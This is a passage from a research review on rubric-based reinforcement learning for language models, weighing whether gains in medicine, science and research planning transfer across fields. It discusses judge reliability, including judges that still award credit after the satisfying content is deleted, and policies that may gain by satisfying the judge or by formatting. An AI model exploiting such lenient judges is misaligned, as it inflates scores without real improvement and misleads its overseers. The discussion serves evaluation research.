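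Zhu and colleagues credit the pairwise advantages with restoring instruction following, because IFEval rises from 44.4 to 74.7 when these advantages are added. But they affected only 90 of the run's 15,456 groups of responses. The IFEval score is higher at four checkpoints, but all four come from the same two runs. The runs also differed well beyond the affected groups. One run had larger updates in 432 of 483 steps, although only 77 steps contained a pairwise advantage. Two runs that diverged by chance would look much the same, and only repeated runs could show whether the pairwise advantages caused the improvement.

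In a single run with the larger Qwen3-32B, HealthBench-Hard rose from 9.5 to 33.2, GPQA from 56.3 to 61.1 and WritingBench from 74.5 to 79.3, while the average of the five medical exams fell by 0.6 points. IFEval rose slightly, from 87.3 to 88.0, so the smaller model's loss of instruction following may come from its size or its training settings.

The GPQA gain is the best evidence here for transfer out of medicine, because scores on that exam don't depend on a judge's rating of quality. Oddly, a mostly medical training set helped more with graduate science than with medical exams. Perhaps the trained model learned to work through problems more fully, which helps with calculations but can't supply facts it doesn't know. Some of the gain could also come from stating answers more readably. MedGemma scored 10.9%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it probably lost many points to unreadable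 or missing answers. The starting model may have lost some the same way.

None of the seven runs used a reward without rubrics, so it is unclear whether the GPQA gain depended on them.

### High HealthBench scores without exam gains

Other medical studies are consistent with the split between HealthBench and exam results. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on medical consultations. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a rubric for each consultation, using similar cases and criteria from the 4,000 easier HealthBench conversations as examples. When GPT-4.1 graded the answers, the model's HealthBench-Hard score rose from 7.0 to 27.5 with about 2,000 training consultations, 33.6 with 8,000 and 37.3 with 28,000.

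ConRub-Med's 39.0 is slightly higher, with far fewer prompts. Its three evaluation passes ranged from 37.9 to 40.0, but that range doesn't include variation between training runs, so the lead over 37.3 may not mean much. ConRub-Med reached this score without using HealthBench's rubrics as examples. Wang and colleagues found that examples written by several language models worked about as well as HealthBench's own (15.6 against 15.3 in a shorter comparison with another judge). Copying the benchmark's style of rubric is therefore unlikely to explain most of these gains.

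The main experiments in *InfiMed-ORBIT* use only HealthBench-Hard, so they give no evidence of transfer out of medicine. They do show how uneven the gains can be within it:

| Part of HealthBench-Hard | Starting model | After 28,000 consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency referrals | 9.3 | 51.6 |
| Asking for missing context | 8.5 | 50.5 |
| Health data tasks | 0.0 | 10.8 |
| Completeness | 0.8 | 48.9 |
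| Accuracy | 24.1 | 38.1 |
| Communication quality | 57.5 | 42.1 |

The first three rows are themes and the last three are axes of quality. The policy improved most on the skills a consultation requires, and much less on tasks such as writing a clinical note. Completeness rose more than three times as much as accuracy, and communication got worse.

Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-32B on HealthBench's 4,000 easier conversations, with the model judging its own answers. Its HealthBench-Hard score, graded by GPT-4.1, rose from 14.7 to 50.0. In a similar trade-off, completeness improved but communication quality fell. They tested only on HealthBench, which they name as the study's main limitation.

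Training for exams does not seem to help with HealthBench-Hard either. Wang and colleagues tested five small medical models, most of them trained mainly on structured questions or reasoning problems, and all five scored zero. One of them, HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, beats ConRub-Med on MedMCQA by almost four points. So transfer between formats is weak in both directions. In a later experiment that added up rubric points, MedQA scores even dropped.

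### The PubMedQA gains in MetaRubric

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) trained three small models on PubMedQA's non-test questions, using rubrics that each contained the correct yes, no or maybe. They report accuracy 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 points higher than GRPO with a static judge. This apparent exception shows that a policy can learn a test from practice questions with known answers, but it doesn't show transfer.

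| Model | Before training | GRPO, static judge | Best other method | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 52.6 | 72.4 | 76.6 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.2 | 70.0 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
| Gemma-e2b | 48.0 | 51.6 | 70.8 | 72.0 |

MetaRubric beats the best other reinforcement learning method by only 1.8, 0.2 and 1.2 points, or nine, one and six questions out of 500. Its starting scores are also unexpectedly low. Zhu and colleagues measured 76.4% for what appears to be the same untrained 4-billion-parameter model, only two points below MetaRubric's trained policy. Differences in prompting or in how answers were extracted may account for much of the apparent improvement.

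Besides revising the rubric's criteria and their weights during training, MetaRubric pairs each prompt with a version in which one relevant fact differs. Each criterion's score is the lowest of three, which measure whether the response satisfies the criterion, contains the required content, and supports the claim. On benchmarks other than PubMedQA, the reward also includes information recovery, which is the accuracy of a small reader model that sees only the response and answers multiple-choice questions about the case. Fan and Yoon built no such questions for PubMedQA, so information recovery can't explain the gains there. It may have contributed to the gain on HealthBench-Hard, where the 4-billion-parameter model scored 13.0 for accuracy, against 10.6 with ordinary GRPO.

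Fan and Yoon also tested LLM judges. They took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. This is a further reason to doubt the size of Gunjal and colleagues' HealthBench gains, which were measured with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

### Learning from a rubric without a judge

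The judges' unreliability raises the question of how much of the benefit comes from the reward. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) removed both the judge and the reward. They had found that a model scores 31 to 46 points higher when the rubric is in its prompt, so they trained the model to answer as it does with the rubric, but without seeing it.

The method uses two copies of one model. The student sees only the prompt $q$ and writes a response $y$. The teacher, whose weights stay frozen, sees the prompt and the rubric $R$. For each position in the student's response, the teacher computes how likely every possible next token is, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by minimising

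$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D\big(\pi_S(\cdot \mid q, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot \mid q, R, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $T$ is the response's length and $D$ measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities. GRPO gives a whole response one number, while this method gives a target for every token.

Rezaei and colleagues compared it with GRPO on four Qwen models, training separate policies on RubricHub's medical and science prompts. GPT-4o-mini was the training judge for GRPO, and GPT-5.4 graded all the tests. The table gives average gains over the starting models, in points.

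| Training | Test | GRPO | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | New RubricHub medical prompts | 7.1 | 8.8 |
| Medicine | HealthBench | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| Science | New RubricHub science prompts | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Science | ResearchQA | 6.1 | 6.3 |

Rezaei and colleagues call HealthBench and ResearchQA out-of-distribution tests. HealthBench also covers medicine, so the gain there is transfer to other prompts and rubrics, not to another subject. ResearchQA is a better test of transfer between subjects because it covers many fields, but a single overall score can't show whether the science policies improved in fields far from science. The team also didn't test the medical policies on science or the science policies on medicine.

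The similar gains suggest that much of the benefit comes from the rubric's content, even without a judge to turn it into a reward. At test time the student is given neither the rubric nor the particular facts in it, so what carries over to a new prompt must be more general, such as a tendency to include warnings or alternative diagnoses. This would explain why the student recovers only about 20% of the teacher's advantage in medicine and 11% in science, since much of the rest probably depends on details of the individual rubric. It would also fit the flat exam scores in *ConRub-Med*.

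The reward still matters. With a stronger training judge, GRPO matched self-distillation on medicine and beat it on science, 39.2 to 35.9. GRPO also averaged somewhat higher on HealthBench, although each test had only 300 prompts and most results come from one run.

Training with the reward also reduced accuracy. Rezaei and colleagues had GPT-5.4 extract and check the medical claims in one model's HealthBench answers. Before training, an answer contained about 16 claims, of which five were false. After GRPO, it contained 38, of which 17 were false, so training had added more false claims than true ones. After self-distillation, it contained 26, of which nine were false. GPT-5.4 checked the claims without searching for sources, so the exact rates are uncertain.

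## Rubrics from technical documents tested on mathematics and science exams

Bhattarai and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory trained an 8-billion-parameter model on rubrics drawn from about 100,000 technical documents, then gave it four exams with fixed answers. Its scores rose by about eight points on the two science exams and by one to three points on the two mathematics exams. No judge marked these exams, so the model can't have gained by exploiting a judge's quirks. But before training, the model did no better than guessing on the science exams, and the team did not use them to test any other kind of training.

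### From documents to rewards

The documents came from a collection derived from the US Office of Scientific and Technical Information. For each document, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote questions that made sense without the text. Each question came with a source passage and a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria listing required elements and expected keywords. This produced about 100,000 questions, 70% of which went into training.

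The policy, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, received only the question. The training judge, the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, also received the passage and the rubric. The reward used explicit aggregation, except that the judge could give partial credit on a criterion.

Bhattarai and colleagues argue that scoring several criteria gives a less noisy reward than giving one overall score, because the judge's random errors partly cancel. If the error on each criterion is independent with variance $\tau^2$, the error in the reward has variance $\tau^2/M_{\text{eff}}$, where $M_{\text{eff}} = W^2/\sum_j w_j^2$ and $W$ is the sum of the criteria's weights $w_j$. For the boric acid rubric, $M_{\text{eff}}$ is $5.3^2/4.37$, or about 6.4, so its seven unequally weighted criteria reduce the variance about as much as 6.4 equally weighted ones would. Errors shared across criteria don't cancel, such as those of a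 judge that gives credit for expected keywords wherever they appear.

Training raised the score on held-out questions and rubrics from 26.1% to 71.7%. Fine-tuning on question-answer pairs from the same documents reached 41.8%. The judge used in training also graded this test, so some of the gain may come from learning to satisfy that judge. Bhattarai and colleagues used this score, not exam results, to choose which checkpoint to test on the exams.

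### The size of the exam gains

GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and MATH contains harder competition problems. GPQA-Diamond is a subset of GPQA Main. The numbers of extra correct answers in the table are calculated from the reported percentages and the standard exam sizes.

| Exam | Questions | Before | After | Extra correct answers | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
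| GSM8K | 1,319 | 84.53% | 85.44% | 12 | 0.7 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 50.06% | 52.88% | 141 | 2.8 |
| GPQA Main | 448 | 25.22% | 33.93% | 39 | 2.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 24.24% | 32.32% | 16 | 1.8 |

The last column treats the scores before and after training as independent. For GPQA-Diamond, the standard error of the difference is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2424 \times 0.7576}{198} + \frac{0.3232 \times 0.6768}{198}} \approx 0.045$$

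The gain of 0.081 is 1.8 times that. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about 7% of the time.

Both models answered the same questions, so the result could be somewhat stronger than this. Its strength depends on how many questions only one model got right. If the models' answers were unrelated, there would be about 80 such questions, and $16/\sqrt{80}$ again gives 1.8. With only 50, the figure would be 2.3. Bhattarai and colleagues don't report how many there were.

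GPQA Main includes all the Diamond questions, so its apparently firmer result is not independent of the Diamond result. If the models did equally well on the Diamond questions in both tests, the number correct on the other 250 rose from 65 to 88, a gain of 2.2 standard errors. Taken together, the science gains are unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of questions. Bhattarai and colleagues describe them as single-run evidence, however, so they could still be due to chance in training.

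The MATH gain is much smaller in points but about as well measured, and the GSM8K gain is indistinguishable from zero. Bhattarai and colleagues suggest that GPQA scores improved most because the benchmark resembles the technical questions used in training. That is plausible, but GSM8K scores also had much less room to improve. Since the training documents and GPQA both deal with science, the GPQA gains are mainly evidence of transfer across formats, while the MATH gain is modest evidence of transfer across tasks.

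### Better answers or more readable ones?

Before training, the model got 48 of the 198 Diamond questions right, close to the 49.5 expected from guessing. It may have had almost no ability to answer these questions. It may also have lost marks because the scoring program couldn't read some of its answers. For example, it might have chosen the right option 32.3% of the time both before and after training, but with a quarter of its original answers unreadable. Its original score would then have been 0.75 × 32.3%, or 24.2%, and better formatting would explain the whole gain.

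For GSM8K and MATH, a program extracted the final answer and required an exact match. For GPQA, Bhattarai and colleagues mention only a standard multiple-choice protocol, which could mean finding a letter in the response or comparing the probabilities the model gives to the four letters. Formatting matters much more in the first case. They scored both models with the same prompt and program, but formatting could still affect the comparison if training changed where the model puts its answer.

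In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured how large this effect can be by scoring the same responses with different answer-reading programs. The responses came from released models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, training raised Qwen2.5-7B's measured accuracy by 30.6 points when the program looked only for a boxed letter, but by 9.8 points when it also accepted answers stated in ordinary text. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics, 82% of the gains measured with programs from public code disappeared when answers in ordinary text were also accepted.

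This percentage can't be applied directly to the Los Alamos result. Lyu did not test GPQA, and the four pairs began with models that had no instruction tuning, which probably state their answers less consistently than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On a pair of 32-billion-parameter models, only about 2% of the gain came from format. In a pilot with Llama-3.1-8B, training moved answers to places that Lyu's program didn't read, and the measured score fell by 19 points. The share of readable GPQA answers before and after training would show whether anything like this happened at Los Alamos.

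### A small judge and a similar gain

In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extracted the GPQA answers more carefully. Their prompt asked for a boxed letter, and GPT-4o identified the chosen option whenever the program couldn't find that letter. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, averaged over four orderings of the answer options, rose from 33.5% to 38.8%.

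The policy was Qwen3-4B-Base, trained on 1,600 prompts from RaR-Science. The judge was a 1.7-billion-parameter model. A small classifier, called a probe, used the model's internal activations to estimate the probability that a response met each criterion, so the model did not write verdicts. Xie and colleagues trained the probe on GPT-4o's verdicts for 500 responses, at a cost of about $2.43.

The gain is about ten questions, or roughly 2.4 standard errors when the error is estimated from the variation between the four orderings. That estimate leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of questions. The calculation used for the Los Alamos scores gives 1.1 standard errors, and the right figure probably lies between the two. Gunjal and colleagues found a similar gain of 5.9 points with prompts from the same dataset, which makes a real improvement more likely but doesn't show that the rubrics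 caused it.

Xie and colleagues trained policies with five judges but report a GPQA result for only one. A result would have been especially useful for the policy whose judge was an 8-billion-parameter model with a probe. Late in training, that judge gave nearly every response almost full marks, with an average standard deviation of 0.0005 within a group. The policy's score on held-out science rubrics, as marked by GPT-4o, still rose from 23.2% to 50.6%, compared with 64.3% for the best policy.

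Its rewards may have been more informative earlier in training, and standard GRPO magnifies tiny differences between rewards when it divides by their standard deviation. But the result raises the possibility that a model without instruction tuning can improve a lot with a poor reward.

### The same questions with other rewards

Only one of these studies compared rubrics with ordinary verifiable rewards on the same questions. In *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) used about 10,000 questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They trained one policy with a reward for the correct final answer, another with a rating against a reference answer, and a third with rubric rewards.

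OpenAI's o3 wrote factual criteria, which cover the final answer and intermediate results, and process criteria, which cover the reasoning. A response that meets all the factual criteria gets full marks, even if it uses an unexpected method. Any other response gets a score equal to the weighted share of criteria it meets.

The full method, RGR-GRPO, adds a rewriting step. If none of the policy's first seven responses meets every criterion, the policy rewrites the best one with the failed criteria in its prompt, and the new version joins the group. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, including the average over twelve benchmarks.

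| Training | Average | MATH | GPQA Main | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 44.6 | 64.0 | 31.0 | 29.3 |
| Correct final answer | 52.3 | 73.2 | 32.7 | 35.4 |
| Rating against a reference | 52.7 | 73.5 | 32.6 | 34.8 |
| Rubric | 53.7 | 73.9 | 35.5 | 36.4 |
| Rubric with rewriting (RGR-GRPO) | 55.8 | 75.2 | 36.7 | 38.9 |

A reward that checked only the final answer produced 85% of the average gain from rubric rewards. The model trained with rubric rewards answered two more questions correctly than the answer-only model on GPQA-Diamond and scored 2.8 points higher on GPQA Main. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the answer-only reward produced about 90% of the rubric's average gain.

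Removing the process criteria, which make up 72% of all the criteria, also lowered the average only slightly, from 53.7 to 53.5. So most of what the policy learned from these rubrics seems to come from checks of correctness. RGR-GRPO leads the answer-only reward more clearly, by 3.5 points on average, but more than half of that lead comes from the rewriting step.

Some of the improvement over the starting model may again come from format, since Lyu's study also included Qwen2.5-7B. Bi and colleagues report the best of ten checkpoints for each method, which inflates the gains. These problems matter less when comparing the trained policies, because they all learned from the same questions and had the same number of checkpoints.

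Bi and colleagues treat two of their 14 benchmarks, CS-Bench (computer science) and MedMCQA (medicine), as outside the training domains. The other twelve test mathematics, physics, chemistry or a mixture of subjects. The training and validation data contained only 48 computer science questions and 52 health questions, about 0.5% each. All the trained policies improved on the two outside benchmarks, and RGR-GRPO did best. This is direct evidence of transfer across subjects, but the policy trained only on correct answers also improved, so the transfer did not require rubrics.

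### Would any reward have worked?

A stricter comparison would use a reward that does not depend on whether an answer is right, as Shao and colleagues did in *Spurious Rewards* (2025). According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable rewards, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Lyu notes that rewarding the model only for putting an answer in a box added 13.8 points.

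Llama and OLMo2 (an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI) improved little or got worse with random rewards. Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer contest.

Researchers still disagree about why random rewards can help. Shao and colleagues suspected the clipping in GRPO. With a limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.02 can rise only to 0.024 before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further, while a token at 0.9 never reaches its limit, which would be 1.08. Random rewards could therefore strengthen whatever a model already tends to do, such as the code-like reasoning that helps Qwen2.5-Math with mathematics.

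Others suspect that Qwen2.5 had memorised test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that such training makes Qwen2.5 recall memorised answers.

Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2 on the same responses with the same random rewards. One checkpoint came from the end of the model's main pretraining and the other from soon afterwards, when its training data had become more focused on particular tasks. The later checkpoint gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one 0.6. With a second set of responses, the gains were 13.7 and 2.9.

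The prompt also affected accuracy. In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. In the best run from one checkpoint, accuracy rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random, accuracy did not exceed 23% in any evaluation.

Individual runs varied widely. The average gain of 4.5 points for the later checkpoint included one run that rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. An informative reward should give steadier results, but relying on a single run is still risky.

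The Los Alamos study used Llama, on which random rewards have a weak effect, so its MATH gain is harder to dismiss than a similar gain on Qwen2.5 would be. The other two studies used Qwen models, so they need a control with random rewards more. But even on Qwen, a poor reward doesn't always help, as Gunjal and colleagues found with their generic rubric.

### The same training on different models

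The starting model also matters when the reward is informative. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems with verifiable rewards. They used no rubrics or science questions.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
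| GPQA-Diamond | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

The models' scores moved in opposite directions on 8 of the 14 tests outside mathematics. Qwen's GPQA gain of 4.9 points is about as large as the gains from science rubrics in Xie and colleagues' and Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, so a Qwen model can gain this much on GPQA without rubrics. The models differ in size across the experiments, though, so this doesn't prove that mathematics training would have worked equally well in theirs.

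Gemma's loss on GPQA is less certain. In a second evaluation, Cheng and colleagues sampled 1,024 responses to each question, and Gemma's average accuracy fell only from 39.0% to 38.6%, while Qwen's rose from 36.7% to 46.0%. The untrained Qwen model had scored 42.4% in the first evaluation, so changing the sampling settings and number of samples moved its score by almost six points, as much as some of the rubric gains. Scores from before and after training should therefore be compared under the same settings, as Bhattarai and colleagues did.

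Cheng and colleagues explain the differences with a simplified model of reasoning. In this model, training makes some strategies more common and others rarer, and leaves the relative preferences among the surviving strategies unchanged. If $S$ is the set of strategies that training favours for a new question, and $V$ is the set that works on it, the probability of choosing a working strategy after training is

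$$P_{\text{after}}(V) = \frac{P_{\text{before}}(S \cap V)}{P_{\text{before}}(S)}$$

Suppose a model answers a chemistry question by calculating 30% of the time, recalling a fact 50% of the time and guessing the other 20%. If mathematics training makes it always calculate, its chance of choosing the right approach rises from 30% to 100% when the question requires calculation, but falls from 50% to zero when the question requires recall.

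The formula depends on idealised assumptions about training, but Cheng and colleagues found some narrowing in practice. On 240 questions, the average number of distinct strategies in Qwen's responses fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Rubrics that reward complete working could have a similar effect.

The experiment can't separate the effect of model family from that of instruction tuning, because Gemma had been tuned to follow instructions and Qwen had not. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had also been tuned this way, so the gains Bhattarai and colleagues report can't simply come from learning basic instruction-following habits that the starting model lacked. That explanation might be possible for the Qwen base models.

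### Controls in the three rubric studies

The table shows which alternative explanations each study could test.

| | Bhattarai and colleagues | Xie and colleagues | Bi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen2.5, 3B and 7B |
| Exam scores for other training on the same questions | None | None | Answer-only reward and reference rating |
| Random or format-only reward | None | None | None |
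| Reading of GPQA answers | Method not specified | Boxed letter, with GPT-4o as backup | Exact match |
| Checkpoint tested | Best held-out rubric score | Fixed step | Best of ten |

Bhattarai and colleagues could have filled one of these gaps with little extra work by testing on GPQA a model they already had, which was fine-tuned on answers from the same documents. This would have shown whether the gain required reinforcement learning, but they tested that model only on the held-out rubrics. Another simple control would be to reward Llama for stating a readable final answer, which requires no judge. If that reward also raised its GPQA-Diamond score from 24% to about 32%, there would be little reason to attribute the gain to the rubrics.

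## Research-plan rubrics tested across scientific fields

The most direct way to measure transfer across fields is to train a separate policy in each field and test them all on the same task in every field. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) did this with research plans in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They trained three policies on research goals from different sources: machine-learning papers, medical papers, and arXiv preprints (papers posted before peer review). A jury of three language models judged that each policy improved outside its own field. Human experts checked only the machine-learning policy, and only on machine-learning goals.

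### From a paper to a graded plan

Llama-4-Maverick, an open model from Meta, extracted up to three new ideas from each paper. For each idea it wrote a research goal, which sets out the problem and constraints the researchers faced before they had the idea. It also wrote a reference solution and 15 criteria for a good plan. Claude Sonnet 4 then cut the criteria to ten and kept the best example from each paper. This produced 6,872 training goals in machine learning and 6,573 from arXiv.

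For one goal, the plan should describe a system that automatically fixes gaps and errors in the documentation language models read before using software tools. The system should make these corrections as models try the tools out. About half of the ten criteria repeat requirements from the goal, such as full automation. The rest add requirements, such as trying a wide range of uses and deciding when to stop editing.

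A plan earns no credit for merely mentioning a point. For each criterion, the judge checks the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines. That part should cover everything the criterion asks for, give specific detail, contain no overlooked flaws, justify its choices, avoid needless cost and effort, raise no ethical problems, and be consistent with the rest of the plan. A single violation loses the criterion. With ten criteria, the reward is

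$$r = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\prod_{g=1}^{7}(1-v_{jg}) - p$$

where $v_{jg}$ is 1 if the judge finds a violation of guideline $g$ on criterion $j$, and 0 otherwise. The penalty $p$ is 1 if the plan runs over 750 words or lacks the required tags. Suppose a plan addresses eight criteria, but two of them vaguely and one at needless expense. It earns 0.5. At 760 words it would earn −0.5, less than a short plan that meets no criteria at all. Goel and colleagues added the limit because plans grew much longer in early runs. The policy could still reason at any length before writing the plan.

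A frozen copy of the starting model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, served as the judge during training. Judging was easier than writing a plan because the judge received the rubric and the reference solution, while the policy received only the goal. Models of this size still tended to be lenient, so the instructions required the judge to list a plan's weaknesses before ruling on the criteria.

### Scores inside and outside the training field

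GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 graded the trained models with the same criteria and guidelines. The table shows the average percentage of criteria met across the three graders, with the relative change from the starting model in brackets.

| Policy | Machine-learning goals | Medical goals | arXiv goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.6 | 39.6 | 27.3 |
| Trained on machine learning | 31.4 (+23%) | 41.2 (+4%) | 31.2 (+14%) |
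| Trained on medicine | 29.8 (+16%) | 45.0 (+14%) | 32.1 (+17%) |
| Trained on arXiv | 30.6 (doubtful) | 40.9 (+3%) | 30.6 (+12%) |

Goel and colleagues report gains for the medical policy of 15% on machine-learning goals and 17.5% on arXiv goals, close to the figures in the table. The table's entry for the arXiv policy on machine-learning goals is probably a copying error, because all three judges' scores and error margins are identical to those for the same policy on arXiv goals. A separate breakdown by subject matches the arXiv figure, which suggests that the machine-learning figure is the wrong one.

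On machine-learning goals, the medical policy gained about 72% as much as the machine-learning policy. Transfer to medical goals was much weaker. The machine-learning policy gained only 30% as much as the medical policy, and the arXiv policy 25%. When Gemini graded the medical plans, the machine-learning policy scored 50.6, the same as the starting model. Perhaps medical plans depend more on knowledge of the field, such as which laboratory test suits a particular question. The medical policy also trained for longer, 140steps against 100 for the others, which may have improved its results in every field.

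The oddest result is that training on arXiv goals gave no clear advantage on arXiv goals. GPT-5 scored the medical policy at 26.6 and the arXiv policy at 23.8, while Claude put the medical policy slightly behind, at 27.6 to 27.9. Goel and colleagues speculate that arXiv papers make poorer training material because they haven't passed peer review. The extra 40 steps could also explain the medical policy's higher score from GPT-5.

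The breakdown by subject helps to show how far the gains reach. Each subject has roughly 190 test goals.

| arXiv subject | Starting score | Machine-learning policy | Medical policy | arXiv policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 31.7 | +4.0 | +3.4 | +2.2 |
| Economics | 26.0 | +3.0 | +6.4 | +3.9 |
| Electrical engineering | 30.2 | +5.2 | +2.5 | +2.1 |
| Mathematics | 14.3 | +2.8 | +3.4 | +3.6 |
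| Physics | 26.4 | +5.0 | +6.2 | +3.9 |
| Quantitative biology | 29.9 | +4.8 | +7.2 | +4.7 |
| Quantitative finance | 30.5 | +2.4 | +1.9 | +2.5 |
| Statistics | 29.1 | +4.1 | +5.3 | +2.8 |

All 24 changes are positive. Each change is imprecise because the underlying scores have error margins of about 1.5 points, but a policy that had learned only its own field would not produce this pattern. The medical policy improved most in quantitative biology, which Goel and colleagues attribute to the overlap between biological and medical research. That overlap can't explain its next largest gains, in economics and physics. Similarly, the machine-learning policy improved more in physics and biology than in computer science.

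The test preprints date from August and September 2025, after the release of the models in the study, so the policies can't have recalled them. But the study trained only one policy per field, and the error margins don't include variation between training runs.

### What experts thought of the plans

In the human study, 25 machine-learning experts compared plans from the starting model and the policy trained on machine learning for 100 test goals. Three experts assessed each goal, spending 45 minutes per assessment, or 225 hours in all. They preferred the trained policy's plan in 70% of assessments, with a margin of error of about five points. (The abstract describes this as 70% of goals, but the results section counts individual assessments.) All three experts preferred the trained policy's plan on 31 goals and the starting model's on two. The trained policy's plans received an average rating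 of 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the starting model's.

Results on individual qualities were more mixed. The trained plans won 77.1% of comparisons on meeting the goal's requirements, 72.5% on soundness and 73.4% on likely outcomes. They won only 43.7% on clarity of execution and 36.4% on feasibility, which in this study meant avoiding unnecessary steps and complexity. Training made the plans more thorough but harder to carry out. The version of *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* published at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, adds a comparison with xAI's Grok-4-Thinking, a much larger model. Experts preferred the trained model's plans for 59.6% of goals.

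The experts also rated the criteria, and considered 84% of them at least necessary for a good plan. They applied the criteria far more generously than the jury, passing 73.8% for the starting model and 79.8% for the trained one. This gain of 6.0 points is close to the 5.8 points the jury found on the full test set, which is some reassurance that the jury's averages reflect a real improvement.

On individual goals the jury was much less reliable. Goel and colleagues measured its agreement with the experts' majority preference by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

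$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. The jury's majority agreed with the experts on 69.2% of goals, but chance would give about 56%, so kappa is only 0.297. GPT-5 had the highest kappa, at 0.44, and Claude had the lowest, at 0.08, agreeing with the experts on exactly half of the goals.

This matters for the cross-field results, which depend entirely on the jury's scores. GPT-5's scores agreed most closely with the experts' and also showed the clearest transfer, which gives those results some support. It gave the medical policy 23.4 on machine-learning goals, compared with 18.1 for the starting model and 23.2 for the machine-learning policy. However, GPT-5's agreement with machine-learning experts may not extend to medicine or physics.

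Goel and colleagues also ran a comparison that gives more reason for caution. They asked each judge to choose, without the rubric, between plans from the trained and starting models, using instructions like those for the human study. Each trained model was tested in the field it was trained on.

| Field | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 62.2% | 80.0% | 51.8% |
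| Medicine | 60.7% | 69.1% | 28.5% |
| arXiv | 55.9% | 64.8% | 29.3% |

The percentages are the trained policy's win rates. In medicine and on arXiv goals, Claude usually did not choose the trained policy's plans, although it had given them higher rubric scores. Claude's choices are weaker evidence because it agreed poorly with the experts, but the average ratings were also close, at 7.43 against 7.18 in medicine and 6.92 against 6.83 on arXiv. Part of the rubric gain therefore seems specific to rubric grading, even in the field where the policy trained. Goel and colleagues report no such comparison for a policy outside its own field.

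### What carried over between fields

Smaller experiments help explain the transfer. Goel and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the machine-learning goals with either the ten specific criteria or the seven guidelines removed from the reward. The 30-billion-parameter model was the judge during training, and Claude graded the trained models on validation goals.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Criteria met |
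|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 12.0% |
| Fine-tuning on reference solutions | 3.4% |
| Reward from the guidelines only | 20.9% |
| Reward from the specific criteria only | 19.8% |
| Reward from both | 29.7% |

The guidelines alone produced half of the full gain, and the specific criteria alone produced 44%. The guidelines did much better than the generic rubric in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, which barely helped. The guidelines' contribution may look larger than it is, because the test also applies them. Goel and colleagues therefore had the jury compare plans without the rubric. The policy trained on both kinds of criteria still won 63.4% of comparisons against the guidelines-only policy and 69.1% against the policy trained only on the specific criteria.

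The guidelines are the same in every field, so what a policy learns from them should be useful in all of them. "Explain how you will do it" applies to a clinical trial as well as to a physics experiment. This probably explains much of why the medical policy did well on machine-learning goals. Goel and colleagues could have measured how much by testing their guidelines-only policy across fields, but they tested it only on machine learning.

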